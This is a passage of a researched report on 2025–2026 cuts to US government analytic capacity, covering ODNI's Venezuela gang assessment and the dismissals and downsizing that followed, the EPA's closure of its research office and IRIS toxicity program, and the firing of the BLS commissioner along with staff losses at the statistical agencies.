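On March 24 Joe Kent, acting chief of staff to Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told the council's chairman to "rethink" the assessment by the end of the week. Kent argued that flooding the country with gang members was a hostile act even if Venezuela's government had not specifically ordered it. In an email on April 3, he wrote that the document needed rewriting so it would not be "used against the DNI or POTUS", meaning Gabbard and the president.

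The council finished a second memo on April 7 that added some context but kept the main conclusion. ODNI released a redacted copy on May 5 to the Freedom of the Press Foundation, which had requested it under the Freedom of Information Act and shared it with NPR (Michigan Public, 2025).

The National Intelligence Council's memo, *Venezuela* (2025), described a gang of small, loosely organized cells that mostly commit low-skill crimes. Analysts thought such a group was highly unlikely to be coordinating large-scale migrant smuggling. They reported that Venezuela's government had cleared the gang out of its prison base in 2023, but that its leaders had escaped, possibly with help from low-level military and political leaders. They added that the government may have acted partly to counter press reports linking the gang to President Nicolás Maduro.

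The FBI agreed with the overall assessment but added a dissent. Its analysts believed that some Venezuelan officials helped gang members migrate to the United States and used them as proxies to destabilize several countries. The evidence came from interviews with detained migrants, which analysts at other agencies discounted because the migrants had reasons to offer incriminating stories. Half a page of the memo covers how analysts weighed these law enforcement sources. The memo also lists developments, such as weapons transfers, that might change their conclusion.

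The administration's position therefore had some support inside the government. In a separate memo from January 2025, the FBI said that Venezuela's government was actively enabling the gang's expansion, according to the Miami Herald's *Venezuela weaponized Tren de Aragua gang to hurt the U.S., FBI warned*. But this was the view of one agency, and the council had included a version of it in the joint assessment.

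ODNI's public statements are hard to reconcile with the text of the assessment. Its spokesperson had strongly disputed The Washington Post's earlier account of the assessment, but the released copy confirmed that account, the Daily Herald reported. After the release, a spokesperson told the Washington Examiner (*Intelligence memo disputes Trump claim*) that ODNI fully supported the assessment that the gang was acting with the Maduro government's support. In the released text, only the FBI's dissent comes close to that position, and it refers to "some" officials.

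### The dismissal of the council's leaders

About a week after the memo's release, Gabbard fired Mike Collins, the council's acting chair, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. Each had more than 25 years of intelligence experience. Gabbard's office said the two opposed President Trump but gave no examples (Klepper, 2025, *Gabbard fires 2 top intelligence officials, changes who preps Trump's daily brief*). Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, replied that without evidence, analysts could only conclude that their jobs depended on agreeing with the president. Representative Castro said Gabbard had fired them "for telling the truth" (Castro, 2025, *Congressman Castro Statement on Director Gabbard's Firing of Top Two Officials*).

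ODNI later gave a different reason. Its *Fact Sheet*, published in August 2025, states that Gabbard removed "partisan former NIC leadership" for leaking classified information, apparently referring to Collins and Langan-Riekhof. The fact sheet offers no evidence for this. Somebody did describe the assessment to reporters in March, and the Justice Department opened a leak investigation. But ODNI itself had approved the release of the copy that embarrassed the administration in May.

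Harding suggests that Kent's request may have been innocent. Policymakers often ask analysts to revisit a judgment, and Kent may have wanted them to consider new interviews with migrants. But in the April email, Kent gave the political risk as the reason for the rewrite. The FBI's dissent also relied on reporting only up to February 2024, a year before the council finished its first version.

The memo is poor evidence that the two officials Gabbard fired were biased against Trump. Analysts with that bias would have had little reason to include the FBI's case for his policy or to report that the gang's leaders may have escaped with help from officials. This doesn't prove why she fired them, since they may have caused offense in other ways.

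Outside critics have also accused the council of bias. During the 2026 conflict with Iran, the Middle East Forum's *The Intelligence Community Fails on Iran* complained of "blatant politics" after one of the council's findings leaked. According to the article, the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency had not expected Iran and its proxies to attack countries from Cyprus to Oman, and it suggested that the leak was meant to distract from this failure. Such a failure would be serious, but it would be the fault of those two agencies rather than the council, and a leak reveals little about whether the finding was slanted.

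Kent's pressure did not change the council's conclusion about Venezuela. The dismissals could still affect later assessments, but this would be hard to detect, because an analyst who softens a sentence to avoid trouble probably won't record why, and readers will see only the softened version.

### ODNI 2.0 and the Strategic Futures Group

On August 20, 2025, Gabbard announced a reorganization called ODNI 2.0. She described the office as "bloated and inefficient" and promised to shrink it by more than 40 percent by the end of September, saving over $700 million a year (ODNI (2025)). The plan moved the core work of the centers on foreign influence, weapons proliferation and cyber threats into the council and another part of ODNI. It also abolished the council's Strategic Futures Group.

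Every four years that group produced *Global Trends*, a public report on long-term changes in areas such as population, technology and the economy. The 2021 edition covered the period to 2040. According to the fact sheet, Gabbard's team reviewed a draft of the 2025 edition and found that it violated tradecraft standards in order to promote a political agenda contrary to "all of the current President's national security priorities".

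A forecast can be both badly argued and political, but the fact sheet doesn't quote the draft or name any standard that the draft broke. Conflicting with a president's priorities doesn't breach tradecraft standards, which tell analysts to ignore such considerations. The report was always going to be public, so ODNI could have published the draft and let readers judge. ODNI's *Transparency* page lists many other declassified records, but not the draft.

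Even if the draft was bad, that was a weak reason to abolish the group, because the council could have rewritten it under new leaders. Earlier that year the Pentagon had closed its Office of Net Assessment, so the government lost two of its few long-range forecasting groups within six months.

The charge of bloat is better supported, though the fact sheet overstates it. In the fact sheet, ODNI claims to have "radically expanded in size" over 20 years, but in 2020 it told The Washington Times (2020) that its workforce had stayed steady at 1,700 to 2,000 since 2005. Daniel Hoffman, a former CIA station chief, said the office had "ballooned at inception", which would mean it was too large from the start. The National Counterterrorism Center, the part of ODNI that analyzes terrorist threats, did double from about 500 people to 1,000 in the decade before 2020, but the cuts of June and July 2026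 largely spared it.

The promised savings are also hard to reconstruct. The fact sheet lists annual savings of $7 million, $29 million and $10 million for the three centers, and $40 million for merging the National Intelligence University into another school. These add up to $86 million, about an eighth of the total. If the other $614 million came from cutting 40 percent of 2,000 jobs, each job would have cost about $770,000 a year. Most of the savings must therefore come from contracts, buildings or other expenses that ODNI did not itemize. The government also saves nothing on salary when a detailee goes back to the CIA.

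ODNI's better argument was that the three centers were redundant because council staff already monitored the same threats. That was reasonable as long as the council had enough people to do the work, but within a year it had lost several of its senior officers.

ODNI also issued guidance on keeping intelligence analysis rigorous when agencies use AI to help produce it. A reviewer applying that guidance to a draft about Russia's army has to know enough about the army to recognize a mistake that looks plausible.

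### Pulte's cuts in June and July 2026

Gabbard left in June 2026 because her husband was ill. Trump replaced her temporarily with Bill Pulte, a housing finance official with no intelligence experience. Trump said the office's size had been "way too high for way too long" and wanted Pulte to start dismissing people, according to ABC News' *Trump's acting director of national intelligence begins firings at agency, sources say*.

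Pulte took over on June 19. Within days he had fired six political appointees and sent about 45 career officers back to their home agencies (CBS News, *ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies*). He also asked managers to rank their staff to help decide whom to let go, former officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer (*New acting intel czar Bill Pulte starts trimming staff as Trump urged*, 2026). Will Ruger, the deputy director who effectively led the council, was put on administrative leave.

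The Inquirer also reported the roughly 20 departures from the council. Some of these people chose to leave, and ODNI removed others. The changes at the council had begun under Gabbard. For example, when its second-ranking Russia officer left in 2025, ODNI kept the post empty.

More rounds followed in July. On July 28, hours before the Senate voted on a permanent director, Pulte announced a fifth and "near final" round, which he said left the staff about 30 percent smaller than weeks earlier. He did not disclose how many people this round affected (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote*).

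ODNI's exact size is classified, so most of the available numbers come from congressional aides. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1* reports the July figures, using data that the administration gave Congress.

| Date | ODNI staff | Source |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | About 2,000 | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| August 2025 | More than 500 fewer than when Gabbard took office | ODNI |
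| Mid-June 2026 | About 1,300 | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| Late July 2026, before the fifth round | Little more than 1,000, after about 200 departures since June 1 | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| July 28, 2026 | About 30 percent fewer than "weeks ago" | DiMolfetta, citing Pulte |

The fall from 2,000 to 1,300 is 35 percent, so by this count Gabbard had not reached the 40 percent target when she left, almost nine months after the deadline. Subtracting another 200 gives about 1,100, but some of those 200 people left before Gabbard did, and the 1,300 may already exclude them.

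Pulte's 30 percent figure is harder to check. If he was comparing with the 1,300 people he inherited, it would mean about 390 departures and a remaining staff of around 900. The fifth round would then have removed nearly as many people as all the departures since June 1. That is possible, but he may have been counting from an earlier date.

In 2025 Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, proposed going further by capping ODNI's full-time staff at 650.

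### Firings and detailees

Most of the officers who left in Pulte's first round went back to the agencies that had lent them to ODNI, and such officers outnumber those fired among the 200 departures. They are still government employees, and the CIA or whichever agency lent them can still use their knowledge of Russia or China. Cotton argued that they could focus on "actual intelligence work" at their home agencies (The Washington Times, 2026). He also denied that the June cuts were mass firings, and the numbers for that first round support him.

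His argument is strongest for officers who were duplicating work that their own agencies already did, and weaker for the council. A Russia analyst at the CIA writes for the CIA, and nobody there has the job of making the FBI and the CIA explain to each other why they trust different sources. Without the council, the president might have received one report that Maduro's government used the gang as a proxy and another that it did not, with no explanation of the difference. The council gave readers both views and explained that the agencies disagreed about whether to believe detained migrants.

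Some critics of the cuts also wanted a smaller ODNI. John Sipher, a former CIA station chief in Moscow who has argued for dismantling the office, told The Inquirer that shrinking it made sense but "this isn't the way to do it". Julia Curlee, who worked on intelligence programs in Trump's White House until 2025, called the first firings "performative". In a joint statement, Himes and Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, accepted there was room for responsible reductions but warned against large cuts so soon after those of 2025.

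A review of which joint products the government needs, and how many people it takes to write them, would have addressed much of this criticism. Pulte's ranked lists could help a manager keep the best people in a unit, but not decide whether the council could do without its senior Russia officers.

### Clayton asks some staff to return

Jay Clayton, a federal prosecutor and former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, became director of national intelligence on August 3, 2026. Before his confirmation, Senator Michael Bennet asked whether he would bring back the Strategic Futures Group and rebuild the council, given its "depleted staffing levels". Clayton promised only to review both matters, but wrote that any decision about the size of ODNI's workforce must be based on its mission and legal duties, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Post-Hearing Questions for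 the Record for Walter Clayton* (2026).

Cotton expected Clayton to continue the cuts, Roll Call reported, but by late October Clayton was undoing some of his predecessors' decisions. The New York Times reported on October 27 that he wanted to return ODNI to its traditional functions, including coordination among the agencies. *Secret Chaos Inside Trump's Spy Agency Exposed* (Palmer, 2026), a summary of the Times report, states that he had disbanded Gabbard's team for declassifying old files and cancelled plans for a private dining room that would have taken over the office of the person in charge of the president's daily briefing. But Clayton also tightened limits on executives' travel to save money, and he fired several officials himself.

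On November 6 NBC News reported that Clayton was inviting back some of the people ODNI had let go. The effort had so far focused on detailees, according to Political Wire's *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (2026), which quotes the NBC report.

Detailees are the easiest people to get back. Most have been away only a few months, and those still working at their home agencies have probably kept up with their subjects. But those agencies would have to release them again, and an officer ODNI sent home at short notice in June may not want to return. Getting back people who have left the government would take longer, since ODNI would have to rehire them and might have to renew their security clearances.

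## The end of the EPA's research office

Between July 2025 and the spring of 2026, the EPA closed its Office of Research and Development. Many of the scientists stayed at the agency, but some moved to jobs that had little to do with their training. The EPA also stopped using the office's IRIS program to estimate how toxic chemicals are and gave that task to the offices that write its rules.

### Why research was separate

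The EPA had run a separate research office since its creation in 1970. Its scientists measured and modeled pollution, studied how it harms people and wildlife, and developed ways to clean it up, according to the Congressional Research Service's *EPA’s Proposed Reorganization of Its Office of Research and Development* (2025). The program offices, which regulate air, water, chemicals and contaminated land, used this research to decide whether to act and to assess whether their actions were working.

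Program offices have legal deadlines, so they tend to put urgent work ahead of slow research. For this reason, a 1981 law required the EPA to run a separate long-term research program and spend 15 percent of its research money on it, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing Environmental Protection Through Science and Technology* (2026). Separation also gave the scientists some independence, because people who don't have to write or defend a pollution limit have less reason to make a chemical look safer or more dangerous than it is.

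### How IRIS assessed a chemical

The EPA created the Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS) in 1985 so that its offices would evaluate chemicals consistently. At first the program offices wrote the assessments and agency workgroups agreed on them. In 1996 the EPA moved the work to the research office and added outside peer review. David Fotouhi, the EPA's deputy administrator, gives this history in *Future Development and Use of Risk Assessments*, the April 2026 memo that ended the arrangement.

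IRIS staff first decided which routes of exposure and which vulnerable groups to consider. They searched the scientific literature, discarded irrelevant papers and evaluated the remaining studies. In a study of factory workers that did not account for smoking, for example, lung disease caused by cigarettes could look like an effect of the chemical. Staff then weighed the evidence from people, animals and cells to decide which harms the chemical could plausibly cause. They usually based the final value on the critical effect, the harm that appears at the lowest dose, because protecting people from that should also protect them from the others.

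Suppose the critical effect is kidney damage in rats. Scientists fit a curve to the share of rats with damage at each dose and find the dose at which damage is 10 percentage points more common than in untreated rats. Because the experiment used a limited number of animals, they take the low end of the confidence interval around that dose, say 9 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day.

They then divide by uncertainty factors, which allow for what the experiment couldn't tell them. Here they might use 10 because people may be more sensitive than rats, another 10 because some people are more sensitive than others, and 3 because nobody has tested the chemical during pregnancy:

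Reference dose = 9 ÷ (10 × 10 × 3) = 0.03 milligrams per kilogram per day

The reference dose estimates how much a person can take in every day for a lifetime without appreciable risk. For someone who weighs 70 kilograms, it is about 2 milligrams a day. If the scientists used a factor of 10 to account for the missing pregnancy study, the reference dose would fall to 0.009 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, less than a third as much, even with the same rat data. For many chemicals that cause cancer, IRIS staff instead assumed that no dose was entirely safe and estimated the extra risk from each unit of exposure.

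Review and revision took up more than half the schedule for a standard assessment. The EPA's *Assessment Development Timelines* (2014) allowed 26 months, including 10.5 for the first draft. Other EPA offices, other federal agencies, the public and outside scientists then commented. The target for complex assessments was 39 months, but those covering several routes of exposure typically took many years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Environmental Protection Agency’s Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS)*.

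### How the office closed

In March 2025 the EPA planned to close the research office and dismiss up to 75 percent of its staff, according to The Wildlife Society's *EPA shuts down key scientific office*. The version Administrator Lee Zeldin announced on May 2 emphasized transfers. Program offices would take many of the scientists, and a new Office of Applied Science and Environmental Solutions (OASES), inside the administrator's office, would coordinate research. The chemicals office would gain more than 130 experts to help with a backlog that included over 12,000 overdue pesticide decisions, as Must Read Alaska's *DOGE* reported.

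On July 18 the EPA announced layoffs in the research office and $748.8 million in savings from its wider reorganization. It said the whole agency would shrink from 16,155 employees in January 2025 to 12,448, a cut of 3,707 people, or 23 percent. GAO's later count supports that figure.

The savings are harder to confirm because the EPA gave neither a breakdown nor a time period. They equal about $202,000 for each lost job, which is high for pay and benefits alone. Closing the research office could not account for all the savings, since Congress provided only $501.4 million for all the EPA's research programs in fiscal year 2025. In *The EPA's Fiscal Year 2026 Top Management Challenges*, published in May 2026, the agency's inspector general, its internal watchdog, wrote only that the restructuring was "expected" to produce these savings.

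The EPA did not disclose how many researchers it planned to lay off. OASES formally opened on October 19, and in November a stopgap spending law made the planned layoffs uncertain. Borst (2026) reported in *EPA to formally shutter research branch* that by February 2026 the EPA was promising to reassign the remaining researchers without layoffs or closing any locations. Nearly all the federal layoffs that GAO counted in 2025 were at three other departments, so most of the people who left the research office probably resigned, retired or transferred.

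The EPA had budgeted for about 1,900 full-time positions in the office in fiscal year 2025. In April, Friedman (2026) reported in The New York Times that more than 1,500 of the office's experts had faced layoffs, reassignment or pressure to retire, and that 124 researchers remained. The EPA sent 124 reassignment notices, 35 of which required people to relocate to keep working at the agency, according to *EPA sets 'no surprises' science policy, reassigns researchers* in E&E News.

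The EPA has more than 124 researchers left. An employee who attended a staff briefing told E&E News that OASES would have about 500 staff, many of them from the old office (*Uncertainty looms over EPA's research revamp*). Others from the old office went to program offices.

Congress was divided over the closure. The House Appropriations Committee supported the EPA's request to cut research funding by 40 percent, to $299 million, while its Senate counterpart proposed a 2 percent cut and wanted the EPA to halt the reorganization. The requested cut is hard to explain as a way to move science closer to regulators, since moving scientists between offices doesn't require cutting research funding.

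### What happened to the work

Some reassignments wasted expertise. Friedman found that the EPA had sent a doctor who specialized in lung health to a finance office and told an epidemiologist to issue hazardous waste permits. Both still count as EPA staff, but their knowledge will become dated if they stay away from research for long.

EPA scientists had published 61 peer-reviewed studies in 2026 by early May, compared with 339 in all of 2024. Nextgov's *EPA’s research efforts are swayed by administration priorities, official says* (2026) attributes the count to Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), a nonprofit. At that pace, EPA scientists would publish about 180 studies in 2026, nearly half fewer than in 2024. Some of the 61 probably describe work that the old office had finished.

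The research office also left behind more than 41,500 terabytes of data on subjects such as air quality and chemical safety. In May 2026 the inspector general reported that the EPA was still working out which offices should own the data, where to keep it and who should have access.

Fotouhi's memo of April 27, 2026, gave program offices responsibility for all future toxicity assessments. The EPA is keeping finished and draft IRIS assessments online, along with the data behind them, but Fotouhi did not say who would complete the drafts. The EPA now warns users on the IRIS website that the values are "not necessarily intended for use as regulatory levels".

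Fotouhi also told program offices to review their past use of IRIS values and encouraged outside users to do the same. Environmental scientists told ProPublica that this could reopen long-settled standards, such as the limit on arsenic in drinking water. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) advised state and tribal programs to decide whether to keep their IRIS-based standards or develop their own toxicity values. A small state health department would struggle to develop these values because it would need its own toxicologists and statisticians.

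No EPA official appears to have proposed AI as a replacement for the research office or IRIS. The May 2025 plan came closest. According to Must Read Alaska, it anticipated better use of computational tools and AI in future chemical reviews. Fotouhi's memo does not mention AI. The agency uses AI for some scientific data analysis but has refused to release its impact assessments for AI tools it classes as "high-impact". PEER's *Groups Appeal EPA's Refusal to Release Impact Assessments* (2026) describes a challenge to that refusal.

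### The case against IRIS

Fotouhi argues that toxicity values depend on policy as well as science, so the people who set them should know the law under which the values will be used. Choosing an uncertainty factor, for instance, partly means deciding how cautious to be, and different laws call for different degrees of caution. Program offices that disagreed with an IRIS value had to spend time reconciling it with their own legal requirements, which Fotouhi says delayed some health protections. Some of their staff complained that they had little or no part in the assessments. They could comment on drafts, but by then IRIS scientists had made many of the important choices.

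In 2023 the EPA's inspector general found that the chemicals office was missing legal deadlines for reviewing new chemicals because it lacked staff. This supports transferring scientists there, though the office could have received more staff without taking over IRIS's work.

Manufacturers had wanted changes to IRIS for years. The American Chemistry Council, the chemical makers' trade group, had asked for reforms, including more attention to how a chemical causes harm and a check by someone outside IRIS that staff had answered peer reviewers' comments. In February 2026 the council's leader, Chris Jahn, called for the EPA to "eliminate IRIS once and for all", according to Bloomberg Government's *Industry Group Seeks to End Use of Certain EPA Toxicity Values* (2026).

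Fotouhi's main example of excessive caution is ethylene oxide, a gas that sterilizes medical equipment. Critics say the IRIS value was at least 10,000 times lower than the levels that occur naturally in the body. Fotouhi also cites an EPA analysis which found that two statistical choices had made the value up to five times too strict. Those choices explain little of the gap, since correcting for both would still leave the value 2,000 times below the natural level. The gap is a good reason for scientists to check whether the model overstates the danger at very low doses. It doesn't prove that the value is wrong, because a cancer value estimates the extra risk from outside exposure, on top of any risk from the gas the body makes itself.

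Independent reviewers had found problems with IRIS, but also progress in fixing them. The National Academies recommended changes in 2011 after examining a draft assessment of formaldehyde. Its *Review of EPA's Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS) Process* (2014) noted that the EPA had made many of these changes but still had others to make. In 2022, its *Review of U.S. EPA's ORD Staff Handbook for Developing IRIS Assessments* found "significant improvements" and praised the program's methods for reviewing studies as state of the art.

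The 2022 reviewers also criticized IRIS for not acting on earlier advice to consider who paid for a study when judging its risk of bias. Following that advice could have made IRIS more skeptical of research funded by chemical companies, so not all of the program's remaining faults worked against industry.

### The case for independence

H. Christopher Frey, a former head of the research office, calls the IRIS scientists "neutral scientific referees" in *EPA Is Sidelining Its Independent Chemical Referee* and warns that moving their job to policy offices will expose it to political pressure. Frey has an interest in defending the old office, but there is other evidence for his concern. An internal memo by Maureen Gwinn, a career scientist, requires "appropriate political leadership" to support all of OASES's scientific activities. At a House hearing in June 2026, Gwinn said the memo was partly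 meant to make sure that research agreed with the administration's priorities. She acknowledged some delays to projects related to executive orders, according to Nextgov.

Every administration chooses some of what its agencies study, and Gwinn did not say that anyone had altered a finding. In her *Draft Opening Testimony* (2026), she told Congress that the EPA remained committed to balanced peer review, free of conflicts of interest. When the committee's Republican chairman asked whether the reorganization had improved or weakened EPA science, she said it was too early to tell.

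Political appointees had interfered with a toxicity assessment while the research office still existed. In January 2021 the office was about to publish its assessment of PFBS, one of the long-lasting industrial chemicals known as PFAS. According to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *The EPA's January 2021 PFBS Toxicity Assessment* (2023), an appointee ordered a last-minute review of the uncertainty factors, and the final version gave ranges of toxicity instead of single values. Appointees had inserted alternative factors from the chemicals office, which, Perkins (2023) reported, had already approved the assessment twice. The appointees called the change a policy decision. The inspector general found that the new numbers had not had full scientific vetting, and the Biden administration withdrew the assessment.

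A separate research office made this interference easier to detect, though it did not prevent it. The inspector general could compare the scientists' peer-reviewed values with the ones that replaced them. If a program office now chooses convenient uncertainty factors from the start, there may be no earlier values to compare them with.

The new arrangement could also bring back the inconsistency IRIS was meant to fix. In *Adios, IRIS*, Goldhaber says the change may give offices more flexibility but warns that they may again reach different conclusions about the same chemical. Fotouhi wants the offices to cooperate, with support from OASES, but the memo lets each one decide how to release its toxicity information and sets no common procedure for outside review.

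Congress has had trouble checking how the changes are working. In October 2026 Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Zeldin that the EPA had not produced "a single responsive document" in answer to her oversight letters since January 2025. She set a deadline of November 6 for a reply (House Science Committee Democrats, *Lofgren Demands Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests*, 2026).

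## Staff cuts at the statistical agencies and the firing of the BLS commissioner

The government's 13 main statistical agencies also lost staff after January 2025, but unlike the EPA's research office, they had to keep publishing on a fixed schedule. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) had too few price collectors, so staff had to estimate more of the prices used to calculate the inflation rate. In August 2025 President Trump fired the bureau's commissioner after a weak jobs report, claiming without evidence that she had manipulated the figures.

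### Why jobs figures change

BLS in effect assumes that employers that have not yet answered its survey hired and fired at the same rate as those that have. When it revises a jobs figure, it replaces that assumption with the late answers and recalculates its adjustment for seasonal patterns, such as schools letting staff go for the summer.

Small differences between early and late replies can produce large revisions, because the economy has about 160 million jobs. Suppose employers with 70 percent of those jobs answer on time and report growth of 0.1 percent. BLS announces 160,000 new jobs. If employers with the other 30 percent later report a decline of 0.1 percent, overall growth falls to 0.04 percent, or 64,000 jobs, and BLS revises its estimate down by 96,000.

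BLS could avoid most revisions by waiting for the late replies, but then nobody would have a jobs figure for two more months. Erica Groshen, who ran the bureau under President Obama, called revisions "a feature, not a bug" in CBS News' *How unusual are jobs numbers revisions?*

### The dismissal

On Friday, August 1, 2025, BLS reported that the economy had added 73,000 jobs in July. It also cut its estimate for May from 144,000 new jobs to 19,000, and for June from 147,000 to 14,000. The two revisions lowered the estimated job gains by a total of 258,000, or about 0.16 percent of all jobs in the country. According to CBS News, this was the largest two-month downward revision since 1968 outside a recession.

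The same day, Trump announced that he had ordered the firing of Commissioner Erika McEntarfer, a Biden nominee. In a post quoted in Axios' *Amid Trump orders to fire BLS commissioner* (2025), he called the revision "a major mistake" and said that such numbers "can't be manipulated for political purposes". He also called the new figures "rigged" and accused McEntarfer of improving Kamala Harris's chances in the 2024 election, The Washington Times (2025) reported. BLS confirmed the dismissal and named its longtime deputy commissioner, William Wiatrowski, as acting head.

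### Could the commissioner have changed the figures?

Trump accused McEntarfer of both error and fraud, but fraud would have been hard to carry out. The commissioner is the bureau's only political appointee, according to PBS's *Trump seeks to fire Bureau of Labor Statistics director*, and career staff collect the replies and calculate the estimates. William Beach, whom Trump appointed as commissioner in his first term, told CNN that the commissioner doesn't see the figures until the Wednesday before a Friday release, after staff have finished them.

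McEntarfer would therefore have needed help from career employees, any of whom could have exposed her. Heidi Shierholz, a former Labor Department economist who leads the Economic Policy Institute, expects whistleblowers would reveal any real meddling. She argues in Bloomberg Tax's *Trump’s BLS Pick to Contend With Leadership Vacuum, Staff Losses* that Trump's rhetoric and a lack of resources may do more lasting damage.

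The direction of the revisions also makes sabotage unlikely. The first estimates for May and June made the job market under Trump look stronger than it was. An official who wanted to hurt him would have had little reason to publish them.

Brett Matsumoto, the economist Trump chose to replace McEntarfer, told senators in June 2026 that he did not believe anyone had fabricated the data, the Miami Herald reported. Matsumoto was then working at the White House and needed the president's support, so he had good reason not to contradict Trump.

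Critics had more evidence when they accused the bureau of incompetence. *BLS Employment Report Errors Have Been Four Times Larger than Usual* (2025), an article on the conservative media site NewsBusters, compared recent revisions with those of previous years. But a comparison based on a few recent months will almost always look bad if it is made days after an unusually large revision. *What Other BLS Commissioners Should've Been Fired But Weren't* (2025), a post on the economics blog Econbrowser, used Goldman Sachs data to measure two-month revisions since the 1940s as a share of total employment. By that measure, six earlier commissioners would also have deserved dismissal, including Beach, whom Trump kept.

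BLS made avoidable mistakes under McEntarfer, releasing some inflation and employment data at the wrong times in 2024. Revell (2026) reported in *BLS took steps to fix data release failures* that the Labor Department's inspector general found the bureau had taken steps to prevent this but needed more safeguards. The mistakes could have given some investors an advantage, but they did not involve how BLS calculated its figures.

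Labor Secretary Lori Chavez-DeRemer said that replacing McEntarfer would ensure Americans could trust the bureau's data. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump removes official overseeing jobs data* (2025), the economist Arin Dube predicted the opposite, because the president had punished a routine revision. Future commissioners will know that they can be fired over an unwelcome number. They can't easily alter one month's figure, but they influence which surveys BLS keeps and which methods it adopts.

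### A year without a confirmed commissioner

On August 11, 2025, Trump chose E.J. Antoni, a BLS critic at the conservative Heritage Foundation, to lead the agency, according to Reuters' *US consumer prices increase moderately* (2025). Antoni never took office. In January 2026, Trump picked Brett Matsumoto, an inflation specialist who had joined BLS in 2015, and predicted that Matsumoto would "QUICKLY fix the long history of issues" there, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Picks BLS Economist Brett Matsumoto to Head Agency* (2026).

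Trump did not formally nominate Matsumoto until May. The Senate confirmed him on August 7 by 51 votes to 47, and he took office four days later. The close vote is little evidence of what senators thought of him, because they voted on dozens of nominees at once (Mutikani, 2026, *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*).

Five weeks before the vote, 12 of the bureau's 36 leadership positions were vacant. The administration had also proposed cutting the BLS budget by 5.7 percent for fiscal year 2027 and moving the bureau from the Labor Department to the Commerce Department.

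### Staff and products lost

The best overview of the statistical agencies comes from a team that monitors them for the American Statistical Association, a professional society. In July 2026 Pierson, Bowen and colleagues (2026), in *2026 Midyear Update*, combined personnel records, budget documents and information from agency staff. Every one of the 13 agencies had shrunk since January 2025, and six had lost at least a third of their staff. These are some of the largest losses, by number or by share:

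| Agency | September 2024 | Mid-2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | 13,232 | 10,683 | −19% |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | 2,321 | 1,846 | −20% |
| National Agricultural Statistics Service | 800 | 484 | −40% |
| Economic Research Service | 290 | 193 | −33% |
| National Center for Education Statistics | About 100 | 12 | −88% |
| Social Security's statistics office | 70 | 22 | −69% |

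In March 2025 the Education Department dismissed all but three of the staff at its education statistics center, according to Nextgov's *Federal statistical system needs help to meet its ‘basic mission’* (2025). Congress provided $315 million for the center's programs in fiscal year 2025, but the department and the White House budget office agreed to spend only $154 million.

Pierson and colleagues track 74 of the center's studies and tools. By July 2026, 22 were active, nine of them in reduced form, and 25 were inactive. Most of the others had already finished. The center still runs the National Assessment of Educational Progress, which tests students across the country, but has stopped collecting data on subjects such as school crime, teachers and homeschooling.

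The Economic Research Service is back to 193 employees, the same number that GAO counted in 2020 after the agency's move to Kansas City. GAO counted only permanent full-time staff, so the two figures are not quite comparable, but most of the increase in headcount that followed the move is gone. The Agriculture Department is now moving staff out of Washington again and expects many of them to refuse to go.

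The Department of Agriculture's National Agricultural Statistics Service is moving many positions to St. Louis. In early 2026 the service's final estimate of the 2025 corn harvest area differed sharply from its earlier ones. Commentators blamed staff cuts, the weather, changes in planting decisions and farmers' reluctance to answer surveys. In March 2026, 38 percent of farmers answered the service's planting survey, down from 44 percent a year earlier.

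The service plans to send its June survey to about 35 percent more farms. If 38 percent of the larger sample answered, the service would receive about 17 percent more replies than if 44 percent of the old sample had. That would reduce random error, but it would not correct the bias that arises if farmers who ignore the survey plant differently from those who answer. With 40 percent fewer staff, the service has fewer people to check whether they do.

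BLS will publish its state-level estimates of job openings and turnover once a year instead of every month. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which calculates gross domestic product, stopped producing regular accounts of tourism, the arts, small business and the marine economy.

Staff cuts have not always reduced what the agencies publish. The Energy Information Administration's budgeted workforce fell by a third, yet it has introduced new data on natural gas storage and global energy security and made its survey of factory energy use annual. Pierson and colleagues credit the agencies with "remarkable resilience" because most still publish their core statistics on time.

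In an early 2026 survey of more than 500 people who use federal data, 93 percent said that changes to federal statistics had affected their work, and 54 percent called the effect major. Users can notice a late or cancelled report much more easily than a less accurate one, so the survey is better evidence of widespread disruption than of lost accuracy.

The losses have drawn some attention in Congress. *Statistical agency staffing cuts put federal data under new scrutiny* (Heckman, 2026) reported in August that Representative Bobby Scott, the senior Democrat on the House committee that oversees education and labor, was pressing for a September hearing.

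### How BLS measures inflation

The consumer price index is one of the few statistics in which the effects of a staff shortage are visible, because BLS publishes details of how it fills in missing prices. The index measures the average change in what urban consumers pay for a fixed basket of goods and services. Each month BLS collects roughly 100,000 prices and 8,000 rents, mostly through visits and phone calls, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Price Index* (2025).

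BLS divides the country's urban areas into 32 index areas and consumer spending into 243 categories. That makes 7,776 combinations, or cells, such as electricity in the Philadelphia area. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index Calculation* explains that for most categories, staff average the price changes in a cell with a weighted geometric mean:

R = (p₁/q₁)^w₁ × (p₂/q₂)^w₂ × … × (pₙ/qₙ)^wₙ

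Here p is an item's price this month, q is its price last month, and w is its share of spending in the cell, so the weights add up to 1. If R is 1.02, prices in the cell rose 2 percent. BLS then averages the cells, weighting each by how much people spend on it.

The formula needs a price for each item in both months. When a price is missing, BLS estimates it from other data, a method called imputation.

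### Price collection stops in three cities

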